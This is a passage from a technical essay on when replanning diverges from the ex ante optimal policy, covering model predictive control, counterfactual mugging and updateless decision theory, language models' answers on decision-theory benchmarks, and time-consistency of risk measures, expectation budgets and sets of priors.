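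Outside that class, Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024), in *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty*, compared nominal MPC with the best policy that reacts to each disturbance. They used a fixed end date to separate the effect of forecasts from that of a short window. For smooth problems without constraints, they proved that the extra expected cost grows only with the fourth power of the noise level σ. Because the noise averages out to zero, its first-order effects cancel, and ignoring it shifts the chosen control by an amount of order σ². Near the bottom of a smooth cost curve, a small error in the control raises the cost in proportion to the square of the error, so the extra cost is of order σ⁴. Halving a small noise level therefore cuts the extra cost to roughly a sixteenth. *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear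 Control* (2020) contains a theorem giving the same order for MPC with a shrinking window.

These results explain much of the practical success of nominal MPC, but they depend on smoothness. Messerer and colleagues show in a numerical example that the fourth-power rule can fail when constraints limit the state. A plan computed without noise may run right along a limit that a good policy would keep some distance from.

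The pump from the first section is a different kind of exception, with discrete actions and a hidden state. A planner that relies on a forecast of that state has no reason to pay for information about it. If it treats the pump as certainly sound, or as certainly worn, no test reading could change what it does, so it doesn't pay 4 for the test. It runs the pump (worth 50) or replaces it (worth 60) without testing, and misses the 66 available from testing.

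In *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis*, Lin, Hu and colleagues study how inaccurate forecasts affect MPC's performance. They measure *dynamic regret*, the most by which the controller's cost can exceed that of a clairvoyant who knows every future disturbance. The error at each step is the difference between the control MPC applies and the one the clairvoyant would apply from the same state. In the systems they study, the further ahead a forecast error lies, the less it affects the current control. Small errors in the controls keep the state close to the clairvoyant's path, which in turn keeps the next errors small. The regret then stays bounded, and the error at each step goes to zero as the window lengthens and the forecasts improve. The analysis covers nonlinear models and constraints, but only under added conditions on how the constraints bind near the best path.

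A clairvoyant is a higher standard than the ex ante optimal policy, which has to act on the same information as the planner. If the coin in the earlier example lands only after the planner has named a side, the clairvoyant still earns 1, while the best policy takes the safe option and earns 0.6. Even the best policy therefore has a regret of 0.4, so positive regret does not show that a planner made a mistake.

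### When the cruder planner wins

All these comparisons assume that the planner's probabilities are correct. In practice, engineers estimate them from data, and a planner that uses the whole of a poorly estimated distribution can do worse than one that uses only its average. Keehan, Philpott and Anderson, in *On the Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Dynamic Programming and Model Predictive Control*, tested this with a merchant who sells a stock of goods at random prices. The merchant pays to store unsold goods but may get a better price by waiting.

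Both planners received the same N sample prices. Stochastic dynamic programming treated these as the only possible prices, all equally likely, and computed the best policy for that distribution. MPC assumed that every future price would equal the sample average. The researchers then ran both policies for 1,000 periods on new prices from the true distribution. They repeated this 100,000 times, with fresh samples each time, and averaged the results. The true average price was 1 in every case.

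| True price distribution | Sample sizes at which MPC did better |
|---|---|
| Triangular, long tail of low prices | None |
| Triangular, long tail of high prices | Up to 4 |
| Exponential | Up to 10 |
| Lognormal, with a heavier tail of high prices | Up to 50 |

Keehan and colleagues derive a formula for the best policy that shows what goes wrong. With their storage cost of half the square of the stock, and a discount factor of 0.99, a merchant who sees price p should keep a stock of

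0.99 × E[the amount by which the next price exceeds p, or zero] − 0.01p,

or the nearest feasible amount. Suppose the true distribution is exponential, the four samples are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 4.5, and the current price is 1.5. The correct policy keeps about 0.21 of an initial stock of 1. Dynamic programming gives the price of 4.5 a probability of one in four and keeps 0.73. MPC expects 1.5 for ever, sees no gain in waiting, and sells everything. Both are wrong, but MPC is closer. For exponential prices, Keehan and colleagues prove that the expected result of dynamic programming becomes arbitrarily bad as the discount factor approaches 1, at any fixed sample size of two or more, while that of MPC stays bounded. The merchant goes on paying for storage while waiting for a price that hardly ever comes.

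This advantage depends on whether the randomness affects the objective or the constraints. If prices in the objective are random, planning on their average is equivalent, under the paper's conditions, to preparing for the worst distribution with that average, and this caution helps when data are scarce. But planning on the average can amount to assuming the most favorable distribution with that average when the randomness affects the constraints, as with the inflow to a reservoir. Dynamic programming may then be the better choice even with few samples. Keehan and colleagues offer this only as guidance, because the shape of the true distribution also matters.

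In an ordinary problem, an engineer whose replanner falls short of the ex ante optimum can therefore expect to shrink the gap by lengthening the window, putting feedback into the plan, or improving the model. These changes don't help in the transparent boxes problem, because the shortfall there doesn't come from approximation. Even with an unlimited window, full feedback and a perfect model of the predictor, a replanner takes both boxes when it sees the million.

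## Counterfactual mugging worked through under both rules

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, reduced this difficulty to one coin toss and one decision. Omega, an honest being that predicts people's choices without error, has tossed a fair coin. It landed heads, and Omega asks the agent for $100. Had it landed tails, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on heads. The agent knew nothing of the deal before the toss and will never meet Omega again. Nesov has Omega ask on tails, but this version follows Wei Dai, who swapped the sides. A comment under the post points to an earlier version, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007.

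### The two calculations

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai writes the case as a short program that takes the result of the coin flip as input. The agent starts with $100. On heads, the program runs the agent's decision procedure on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if the output is to pay. On tails, it instead runs Omega's prediction of the procedure's output for "heads" and adds $10,000 if the predicted output is to pay. The agent's output for "heads" therefore affects both branches.

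An agent that pays ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses ends with $100 either way. The difference is the figure in Nesov's post:

½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950.

The ex ante optimal policy is to pay if the coin lands heads, so an updateless agent pays after seeing heads. A replanner that has seen heads assigns tails a probability of zero. It compares −100 for paying with 0 for refusing, and refuses. The replanner's policy has an expected value of 0 under the prior.

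As with the transparent boxes, better engineering does not change the replanner's decision. Nothing happens after the payment, so a longer horizon adds nothing. The model of Omega is already perfect, and more computation gives the same two expected values. The replanner's model includes the $10,000 but assigns it zero probability.

### Where the recursion goes wrong

Bellman's recursion values each history by what can follow it. At "heads", the best available value is 0, so the recursion stores "refuse" and sets V(heads) = 0. At "tails", the agent has nothing to choose. The recursion needs a single number for V(tails), but the payoff depends on the policy at "heads", and is 10,000 if the policy pays there and 0 if it refuses. Since the recursion has already stored "refuse", it sets V(tails) = 0 and gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 for the whole problem. This is the correct value of the policy it found,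 but the recursion never compares that policy with paying at "heads", which is worth 4,950.

The mistake is in the maximization at "heads", which leaves out the effect on tails. There, the payoff depends on the action at a history that did not occur. A correct calculation has to put both effects inside the same maximization:

max over a of [½ × U(heads, a) + ½ × U(tails, a)],

where a is the action at "heads" in both terms.

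### How far the numbers can move

Let p be the prior probability of heads, c the payment, R the reward on tails, and r the probability that Omega's prediction is right, whichever policy the agent has. The two policies are then worth

- paying: −pc + (1 − p)rR
- refusing: (1 − p)(1 − r)R

so paying is better by the prior if

(1 − p)(2r − 1)R > pc.

The left side is the amount by which a policy of paying raises the expected reward, and the right side is its expected cost. With a fair coin and the original sums, the values are:

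| Omega's accuracy | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,450 | 2,500 |
| 50.5% | 2,475 | 2,475 |
| 60% | 2,950 | 2,000 |
| 90% | 4,450 | 500 |
| 100% | 4,950 | 0 |

Omega's predictions therefore have to be only slightly better than chance. If they are perfect, paying is best as long as the prior probability of heads is below 100/101, or about 0.99. Omega has to be more accurate when heads is more likely. If the prior probability of heads is 0.9, Omega has to be right more than 54.5% of the time. The replanner refuses to pay in all these cases.

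In these figures, utility equals money, as in Dai's program. If the agent had only $100 and its utility were the logarithm of its wealth, paying could leave it with nothing, which would be infinitely bad, so even an agent following the updateless rule would refuse.

A reader of Nesov's post added a second being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying is worth (1 − q) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth q × $10,000, so paying is better only if q is below about 0.33. The prior an agent uses determines whether it should still take No-mega into account after it has met Omega.

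### When the offer to commit arrives

A replanner can see the value of committing to pay only if it gets the chance to commit early enough. The deadline differs between causal and evidential decision theory, which both condition on observations. Suppose Omega predicts by scanning and simulating the agent, and someone offers the agent a chance to commit at one of three moments.

| Time of the offer | Causal agent | Evidential agent | Updateless agent |
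|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| After the scan, before the agent sees the coin | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| After the agent sees heads | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

Before the scan, committing to pay causes Omega to predict payment, so causal and evidential agents both value the commitment at $4,950. After the scan, the prediction is fixed, so a causal agent expects that committing will cost it $50 on average, whatever Omega has predicted. An evidential agent treats its choice as evidence of what the simulation did, so it still expects to gain $4,950. Once the evidential agent sees heads, it also refuses to pay, because the prediction no longer affects its payoff. All this assumes that the agent is certain it is not the simulation.

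An outside penalty would also make the replanner pay. Nesov describes a contract under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega, so the replanner would choose losing $100 over losing $1,000. But the agent in the puzzle first hears of the deal after the coin has landed, which is too late to sign such a contract.

### Cards, deserts and blackmail

The structure doesn't require a superhuman predictor. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a game in which Alice draws a card, high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. His payoffs reward him for reporting his true belief, and Alice loses p² dollars. They play only once, and Bob is in another room, but he is good at working out how Alice reasons.

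Suppose the two cards are equally likely and Alice draws the low one. Showing it brings p down to 0 and costs her nothing, so under the updateful rule she shows it. But if Alice would show a low card, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high. He then answers 1 and she loses a dollar whenever she draws high, which costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob answers ½ and she loses 25 cents every time. By keeping a low card hidden, Alice gives up 25 cents to save 75 cents when she draws high. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this is equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

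Parfit's hitchhiker is another case of this form. A driver finds someone dying in a desert and will drive them to town only if the driver predicts that they will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once in town, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying, so a replanner would refuse. A driver who foresees this leaves the replanner in the desert.

In blackmail cases, the best policy to choose in advance can be to refuse payment. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 and can do $20,000 worth of damage. The blackmailer predicts with 99% accuracy whether an agent would pay, and threatens only those predicted to pay. An agent that would pay is threatened 99% of the time and loses $990 on average. An agent that would refuse is threatened 1% of the time and loses $200 on average. Once threatened, however, an agent that replans compares losing $1,000 with losing $20,000, and pays.

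These cases differ in who benefits from the updateless policy. One can check this by comparing the two policies under each condition that the agent's policy doesn't affect, such as how the coin lands or whether the predictor makes a mistake.

| Case | Condition | Updateless policy | Updateful policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, perfect driver | Always | Alive, $1,000 poorer | Dead |
| Blackmail | Correct prediction (99%) | 0 | −1,000 |
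| Blackmail | Mistaken prediction (1%) | −20,000 | 0 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Heads (50%) | −100 | 0 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Tails (50%) | 10,000 | 0 |

The hitchhiker gains under every condition, and forum writers call such cases "all-upside". They call counterfactual mugging "mixed-upside", since the agent takes a loss in one branch in exchange for a gain in another. Blackmail is also mixed, but the branch with the loss is rare. The same is true of the transparent boxes, where the agent that would leave the $1,000 behind does worse only when the predictor errs.

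The hitchhiker who pays is alive in the actual world, so an agent can recognize this all-upside gain without going back to its prior. The 4,950 in counterfactual mugging is an average over two branches, one of which the agent knows did not happen. Someone could consistently want a planner to act updatelessly in cases like the hitchhiker's and not in cases like counterfactual mugging, but a planner that chooses a whole policy by the prior acts updatelessly in both.

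### The sure-loss objection and the replies

The argument against paying is that the agent loses $100 for certain and gains nothing in the world it is in. Nesov rules out the usual replies. The deal is unique, so paying cannot earn a reputation. The coin is deterministic, so an agent that believes in parallel quantum worlds cannot justify paying on the grounds that many of its copies receive $10,000 in other worlds. Nesov then asks whether giving up money for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning.

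One commenter replied by imagining that the coin had landed the other way, and Omega explains that it would have paid $10,000, but its simulation of the agent refused to hand over $100. Anyone who heard this would wish to be the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when Omega asks. Another reader objected that the two outcomes are no longer equally likely, and that paying now cannot raise the chance of getting $10,000. In the original Newcomb's problem, an agent that acts as if it had committed itself to taking one box probably finds $1 million in it, whereas an agent that Omega asks for $100 does better by acting as if it had made no commitment.

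Some commenters looked for an everyday equivalent. A lottery company has two tickets left at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. The buyer is away from home, so a friend buys a ticket on the buyer's behalf. It loses, and the friend asks for the $100. One reader agreed that the buyer owes the money, but others pointed out that paying also helps preserve a friendship, which is an ordinary future benefit. The prize also didn't depend on whether the buyer would have repaid the friend. Intuitions about such cases may therefore be of little help in deciding whether to pay Omega.

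Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that rational agents who cannot bind themselves can be exploited in some situations, and that this doesn't make them less rational. Applied to Omega, their argument would imply that refusing is correct, and that the lost 4,950 shows only how useful it would have been to commit in advance. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls this the Binding Principle and rejects it. An agent that can bind itself faces a different decision problem, and doing well in that problem doesn't excuse doing badly in the one where it can't.

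The excuse would be better if no rule could avoid the bad result without binding, but Meacham constructs one that can. "Cohesive decision theory" chooses the act that belongs to the best overall strategy, where the value of a strategy CS is

Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w).

The sum runs over possible worlds w, and ic and iu are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. This is the ex ante formula in different notation, and the evidential version of the rule implies paying Omega. Meacham contrasts the rule with the proposals of David Gauthier, Michael Bratman and Edward McClennen, which depend on the agent having made an earlier plan or commitment. On Meacham's reading, Gauthier's approach would not by itself require Nesov's agent to pay, because the agent had no such plan, whereas the cohesive rule requires no earlier plan, foresight or willpower.

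Several people asked Meacham why an agent should act on its initial probabilities rather than its current ones. Meacham answers that the complaint is circular if "reasonable" just means maximizing expected utility by current probabilities. In Meacham's view, a decision rule is justified by giving the intuitively correct prescriptions. This standard is of limited help with counterfactual mugging, where intuitions conflict. Meacham also admits that the cohesive rule has odd results. Under this rule, an alcoholic should go to a bar because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if the alcoholic expects to give in.

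Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) makes the sure-loss objection with a harsher example, in which someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. Functional decision theory, which is updateless, implies that the person should refuse, because people who refuse rarely receive threats. Schwarz calls this insane because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table", but he concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

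The example depends on an extraordinarily reliable blackmailer. If ruin costs $1 million, a policy of refusing to pay the dollar is better ex ante only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens refusers less than about once in a million times. With a less reliable blackmailer, the agent pays under both rules. Schwarz does stipulate that the blackmailer is extremely reliable, so the objection stands, but refusing leads to the $1 million loss only in a correspondingly rare event.

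A case known as Bomb is an extreme version of this problem. An agent must choose between two boxes and can see a live bomb in the left one. Taking the right box means a few hours of cleaning. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing a bomb, would take the right box. Under the prior, a policy of taking the left box carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death and otherwise avoids the cleaning. An agent that adopts this policy must take the left box even when it sees the bomb. Critics think this refutes the updateless rule. Its defenders answer that someone who would take that risk in advance has no grounds for complaint when it goes wrong.

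The two sides also measure success differently. Schwarz points out that an agent that has already received a threat does better by paying. Updateless agents do better only if one also counts the threats they never receive. He agrees that this wider comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to maximize an agent's lifetime utility. But the result depends on the environment, since somebody might punish agents for being updateless. He would rather change what the agent wants, since an agent with enough pride would refuse blackmail even under causal decision theory.

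An engineer has to choose which decision procedure to install, based on what the engineer believes now. Meacham calls a rule self-recommending if its followers behave in the way that is best by the rule's own standard. He excludes agents who expect to forget things, change their values or break the rule, so none of these can explain why a rule fails the test. Before Omega's scan, paying is the better strategy by the standards of both causal and evidential decision theory, but followers of either theory will later refuse to pay, so neither theory is self-recommending here. This is a strong reason to build a planner that will pay in future muggings. The reason to pay is weaker for an agent that is already in a mugging and never adopted such a rule, which is the case Nesov describes.

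Forum authors have devised a symmetric version to challenge the principle that a planner should ignore unrealized branches. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 either way, and one that always refuses gets nothing. Critics reply that an agent can pay here for its own benefit. If it expects to make the same choice on both sides, paying now is evidence that it will receive $10,000 in the actual world. Omega could weaken that link by asking for $200 on one side. A policy of paying would still gain at least $9,800, but because the two requests differ, the agent would have less reason to treat one choice as a guide to the other. Even so, paying in the symmetric version gains money on both sides, so a person can accept paying there while still refusing in the original.

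### A test that changes one payoff

An experimenter can tell which rule an agent follows by telling it that the coin has landed heads, describing the whole deal, and changing only the payoff on tails, for example from $10,000 to $50. With a fair coin and a perfect predictor, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 when the tails payoff is $10,000, so an updateless agent pays. When the payoff is $50, the policy is worth ½ × (−100) + ½ × 50 = −25 dollars, so the updateless agent refuses. The replanner acts the same way in both cases because it ignores the tails payoff when it compares its options.

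| With $10,000 on tails | With $50 on tails | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | Refuses | The agent is updateless |
| Refuses | Refuses | The agent is updateful, or doubts that Omega can predict it |
| Pays | Pays | The agent has some other motive to pay, such as habit or obedience |

The last row shows why a single question is not enough. A replanner that values generosity enough, by analogy with Schwarz's proud blackmail victim, would hand over the $100 without considering tails.

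Varying the payoff more finely gives a sharper test. An updateless agent should switch from refusing to paying when R exceeds

pc / [(1 − p)(2r − 1)].

The break-even reward is $100 in the original problem, $125 if Omega is right 90% of the time, and $900 if Omega is perfect but the prior probability of heads is 0.9. As a control, the problem can be changed so that Omega pays $10,000 on tails whatever it predicts. The agent's policy then has no effect on the reward, so an updateless agent refuses to pay. An agent that still pays may be reacting to the large number.

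The problem description should rule out later dealings with Omega, which could give a replanner an ordinary reason to pay. It should also specify that Omega predicts without running a simulation, because a replanner that thinks it may be in one can take the tails payoff into account too.

### What language models answer

Studies of language models have mostly tested whether they understand and endorse decision theories. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, created the benchmark DTBench to test both. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with correct answers about the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems, and 130 more about a model's own attitudes. Random guessing would get 40% of the first group right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98%.

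The attitude questions mainly separate causal from evidential decision theory. In comments under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a 2026 review of another Anthropic model, people who worked on DTBench said that only a few questions, including cases like counterfactual mugging and Parfit's hitchhiker, separate updateful evidential decision theory from updateless theories. They tentatively planned to add a separate measure of updatelessness. Cooper listed 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer, leaving out those that mixed in other attitudes. Updateless theories give a different answer on only two of the 17, which is too few to establish how the model treats unrealized branches.

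Models' answers to Newcomb's problem are even less informative. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that leading models from early 2026 take only one box. An evidential agent also takes one box when it cannot see whether the million is there, so this answer doesn't distinguish an updateless model from an updateful one.

Some models name an updateless theory when asked which theory is correct. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. The same experiments show that training can shift such views. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. They scored each answer by its average result against the other answers in its group, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Defecting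 answers never score below that average and cooperating ones never score above it, so training favoured defection.

Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct, even in abstract discussion. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal and two moved the other way. If the same shift carried over to how the agent deals with Omega, it would matter most after Omega scans the agent but before the agent sees the coin, when an evidential agent would still commit to paying and a causal agent would not.

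## Divergence without a predictor: risk limits, budgets and worst cases

In counterfactual mugging, the two rules disagree because a predictor makes the agent's action on one side of the coin affect its payoff on the other. The planner's own objective can also make the rules disagree, even without a predictor. The agreement result assumes that the planner maximizes the expectation of one fixed utility function, so each group of histories contributes to the total independently of the others. Organizations often have other objectives. For example, a bank may want to limit its worst losses, or a public agency may have to meet a budget on average. With such an objective, an unrealized branch can change which action is best, even though the action has no effect on that branch.

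### A limit on the worst outcomes

*Average value-at-risk*, which many authors call conditional value-at-risk or CVaR, is the mean of the worst share α of costs. (Some authors write α for the share they leave out.) For a random cost Z, Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, give the formula

CVaR(Z) = min over τ of { τ + E[max(Z − τ, 0)] / α }.

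The best τ is the threshold at which the worst share α begins.

Suppose a project costs 10 with probability 1/2. Otherwise, the planner chooses between a sure cost of 4 and a gamble that costs 0 or 5 with equal probability. Let α be 3/4, so the planner wants to minimize the average cost over the worst three quarters of outcomes.

| Choice | CVaR at the start | CVaR on reaching the choice |
|---|---|---|
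| Sure 4 | (½ × 10 + ¼ × 4) / ¾ = 8 | 4 |
| Gamble | (½ × 10 + ¼ × 5) / ¾ = 8.33 | (½ × 5 + ¼ × 0) / ¾ = 3.33 |

The ex ante optimal policy is to accept the sure 4, but a replanner gambles when it reaches the choice. It has forgotten nothing, its model is exact, and it uses the same α throughout.

The observation changes which outcomes make up the worst three quarters. At the start, the cases that cost 10 fill two thirds of that set and leave room for only the worse half of the other branch. The gamble costs 5 in that half, so the chance of paying nothing doesn't count in its favour. Once the planner knows it has avoided the 10, the worst three quarters of the remaining outcomes include some where the gamble costs nothing. A planner that carried the original threshold forward would still choose the sure 4.

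The replanner's policy has the lower average cost, 6.25 compared with 7. It does worse only on the average over the bad outcomes, which is the standard its owner chose.

### Which risk measures avoid the conflict

CVaR is *law-invariant*, meaning that it depends only on the probability distribution of the total cost. It is also *coherent*, which requires four things:

- A cost that is higher in every case is never less risky.
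- A sure extra cost raises the risk by exactly its own amount.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- A mixture of two costs is never riskier than the same mixture of their separate risks.

Shapiro and Li restate a general result that a measure with these properties can equal a chain of conditional measures of the same kind, one for each stage, only if it is the expectation or the maximum. CVaR equals the expectation at α = 1 and approaches the maximum as α nears 0. For α between 0 and 1 it is neither, so no such chain exists for it.

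Even minimizing the maximum cost does not guarantee that every optimal plan stays optimal after replanning. In the example, both policies have a maximum cost of 10, so gambling is one of the policies that are optimal in advance. But once the choice is reached, the gamble has a maximum cost of 5 and the alternative 4, so replanning favors the alternative. Shapiro and Li note that a plan can fail in this way when costs can rise in some cases without changing the risk measure.

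One more family becomes available if doubling every cost need not double the risk. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, discuss a theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer, which states that a dynamically consistent measure must be of the *entropic* type if its initial value depends only on the distribution of the total and it gives every possible loss some weight. With λ for the degree of risk aversion, the entropic measure is

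(1/λ) × log E[exp(λZ)].

Kupper and Schachermayer assumed an infinite horizon, and Beiglböck and colleagues prove that two periods are enough to force this form.

The earlier agreement result applies to the entropic measure, because minimizing the measure is the same as maximizing the expectation of a fixed utility function, −exp(λZ). In the example, the planner gambles if λ is below about 0.66 and accepts the sure 4 if λ is higher, whether it decides at the start or at the choice. The drawback is that the decision depends on the size of the stakes. A planner with λ = 0.5 gambles here but would take the sure cost if every amount were doubled.

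### Nested risk measures

Another way to restore dynamic consistency is to stop measuring the total. A *nested* risk measure works backwards from the end, applying a one-step risk measure at each stage to the value of the next. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, write the resulting planning equation as

V(x) = min over a of { r(x, a) + σ(V at the next state) },

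where r is the immediate cost of action a in state x and σ is the one-step risk measure. This is Bellman's recursion with σ in place of the expectation. A replanner solves the same equation from wherever it is, so it has no reason to change the plan.

In the example, nested CVaR values the gamble at 3.33 when the choice arrives, compared with 4 for the sure cost. At the start, it values the policy of gambling at (½ × 10 + ¼ × 3.33) / ¾ = 7.78, compared with 8 for the other policy. The planner therefore intends to gamble from the beginning, and does so. But the original CVaR, which is the average over the worst three quarters of total costs, is still 8.33. The planner has become consistent by adopting the replanner's preference, which doesn't help anyone who wants to minimize the original CVaR.

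The number 7.78 is also hard to interpret. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that nested measures are not law-invariant and that their values can depend on the order in which rewards arrive. The order of news matters too. Under the policy of gambling, the total cost is 10, 5 or 0 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Nested CVaR gives this one distribution three different values:

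| What the planner learns first | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|
| The whole outcome | 8.33 |
| Whether the cost is 10 | 7.78 |
| Whether the cost is 0 | 9.44 |

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025), which applies nested measures to training language models, describes them as the more conservative approach. They often are. For example, if a cost of 100 arises only when ten fair coins, tossed one after another, all land tails, then with α = 3/4 ordinary CVaR is 0.13 and nested CVaR is 1.73. But nesting can also understate the risk, as in the table, where the nested value of 7.78 is below the ordinary value of 8.33.

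CVaR is the highest expected cost that an opponent could produce by multiplying the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α, here 4/3. Both effects arise because ordinary CVaR applies this limit to the whole course of events, while nested CVaR applies it afresh at each step. Over ten steps, the nested version therefore allows a factor of about 17.8. But the limit at each step can also restrict the opponent more. Within the branch containing the gamble, the opponent can treat a loss as certain under ordinary CVaR, but can raise its probability only from 1/2 to 2/3 under nested CVaR.

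Beiglböck and colleagues defend the sensitivity to timing. They argue that two payoffs with the same distribution are different risks if one becomes known early and the other stays uncertain to the end. This is persuasive for a firm that could use early news of a loss to arrange a loan, but less so for the three rows above if the planner can't use the news.

Dynamic consistency also depends on the measure used to judge the later choices. For a broad class of law-invariant measures, Shapiro and Li construct conditional measures under which a given policy stays optimal, as long as no other policy beats it in every case. These conditional measures count only events in which the given policy does no worse than its rivals. In the example, a measure that counted only the losing half of the gamble would favour the sure 4. Since this construction makes so many policies consistent, consistency alone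 is a weak reason for choosing a measure.

### A budget that holds on average

Suppose an agency will face one of two equally likely states. Each unit it spends returns 3 in the good state and 1 in the poor state. It can spend at most 2 units in either state, and its expected spending must not exceed 1. The best plan is to spend 2 in the good state and nothing in the poor one, which returns ½ × 6 = 3 on average.

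A replanner that learns the state and then reimposes the limit cannot follow the plan in the good state, because the plan spends twice the limit there. It spends 1 instead, for a return of 3. In the poor state it also spends 1, which the limit allows, for a return of 1. Its average return is 2, a third less than the plan's, although average spending is the same. A replanner that dropped the limit would earn an average of 4 but spend an average of 2.

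Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, analyse an example of this kind that Haviv published in 1996. A process must spend no more than 12.5% of its time in bad states, in expectation. With probability 1/2 it enters a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the planner does. Otherwise the planner chooses between a safer action that earns $10 per step and a riskier one that earns $20 per step but spends 10% of the time in bad states. Choosing the riskier action would make the overall expectation (20% + 10%) / 2 = 15%, so a policy optimized in advance must use the safer one. But a replanner who reaches the choice compares only the 10% with the limit, and so chooses the riskier action.

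Haviv regarded this as a violation of Bellman's principle. Chong and colleagues reply that the original policy is still optimal at the choice for a problem with a different limit, which allows for what the plan uses elsewhere. If L is the overall limit and the planner reaches a state with probability p, the limit that remains there is

[L − (1 − p) × expected use elsewhere] / p.

In Haviv's example it is (12.5% − ½ × 20%) / ½ = 5%, which rules out the riskier action. For the agency, it is 2 in the good state and 0 in the poor one, as in the plan.

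*Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) builds this adjustment into dynamic programming. Carpentier and colleagues add the remaining limit to the state and let the planner shift that limit between branches, as long as the shifts average zero. The agency's limit starts at 1 and moves up or down by 1. At the end, the constraint must hold in every outcome instead of on average. They prove that a policy based on the ordinary state and the remaining limit is dynamically consistent if the random disturbances at different steps are independent and take finitely many values.

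The adjusted limit can be very loose in rare states. If the overall limit is 1 and the plan uses 0.9 in every other state, a state with a probability of 1% has a remaining limit of 10.9. That may be acceptable for money, since savings in common states can pay for spending in a rare one. It is much harder to accept for accidents, because the plan could then be very dangerous in a rare state just because it is safe in the common ones. Chong and colleagues share this concern about unlikely states and recommend that constraints apply only to things the planner controls.

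An engineer who finds the adjusted limit unacceptable probably should not have written the constraint as an average. If the agency's problem instead had a separate limit of 1 in each state, no policy could earn more than 2, and the two rules would agree.

### Worst cases over a set of priors

A planner that doesn't trust any single prior can use a set of them and choose the policy with the highest expected value under whichever prior in the set is worst for that policy. The usual way to update the set is to apply Bayes' rule to each prior separately. Grünwald and Halpern (2014) show with a small example in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* that updating this way can reverse the original plan.

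In a factory version of the example, two thirds of the components are sound. Each has a red or a blue label, and the planner does not know how the labels relate to quality. It must predict whether a component is sound, and loses 1 if it is wrong. Before seeing the label, the best policy is to predict "sound" whatever the colour, with an expected loss of 1/3. After a red label, the updated set includes priors under which every red component is sound and priors under which none is. The best guarantee is now an expected loss of 1/2, which the planner gets by predicting at random with equal chances. A blue label has the same effect.

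The replanner's expected loss is therefore 1/2 under every prior in the set, compared with 1/3 for the original policy. The replanner can foresee this before it looks at the label. Because the updateful rule does worse whichever prior is correct, the case against it is stronger than in the CVaR example, where it saved money on average.

Grünwald and Halpern trace the reversal to two different games against an opponent who picks the prior. If the opponent has to pick before anyone sees the label, the best choice both before and after the observation is always to predict "sound"; if the opponent can pick afterwards, it is to predict at random. The first game fits a fixed but unknown fact about the factory, and the second fits an attacker who reacts to events. Hill (2020) also denies that there is a real conflict, arguing that standard treatments misstate the principle of dynamic consistency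 and that a better statement removes the conflict.

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, identify a property of the set of priors that rules out such reversals. A set is *rectangular* if one can take the probabilities of the next observation from any prior in it, combine them with posteriors from any others, and always get a prior that is already in the set. The guaranteed value of a policy then splits by observation:

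min over priors of E[U] = min over m of Σ m(o) × min over p of E_p[U | o],

where m gives the probabilities of the next observation o, and p is one of the posteriors after o. Since the worst posterior in one branch no longer restricts the others, the planner can work backwards and optimize each branch separately.

Their example of a set without this property is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. The planner thinks the share of blue balls is between 1/6 and 1/2. Someone draws a ball and tells the planner whether it is green. A green ball pays 1. Otherwise, the planner bets on red or blue and wins 1 if the bet is right.

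| Bet if not green | Guarantee at the start | Guarantee after "not green" | Guarantee at the start, rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/2 | 0.4 | 1/2 |
| Blue | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 |

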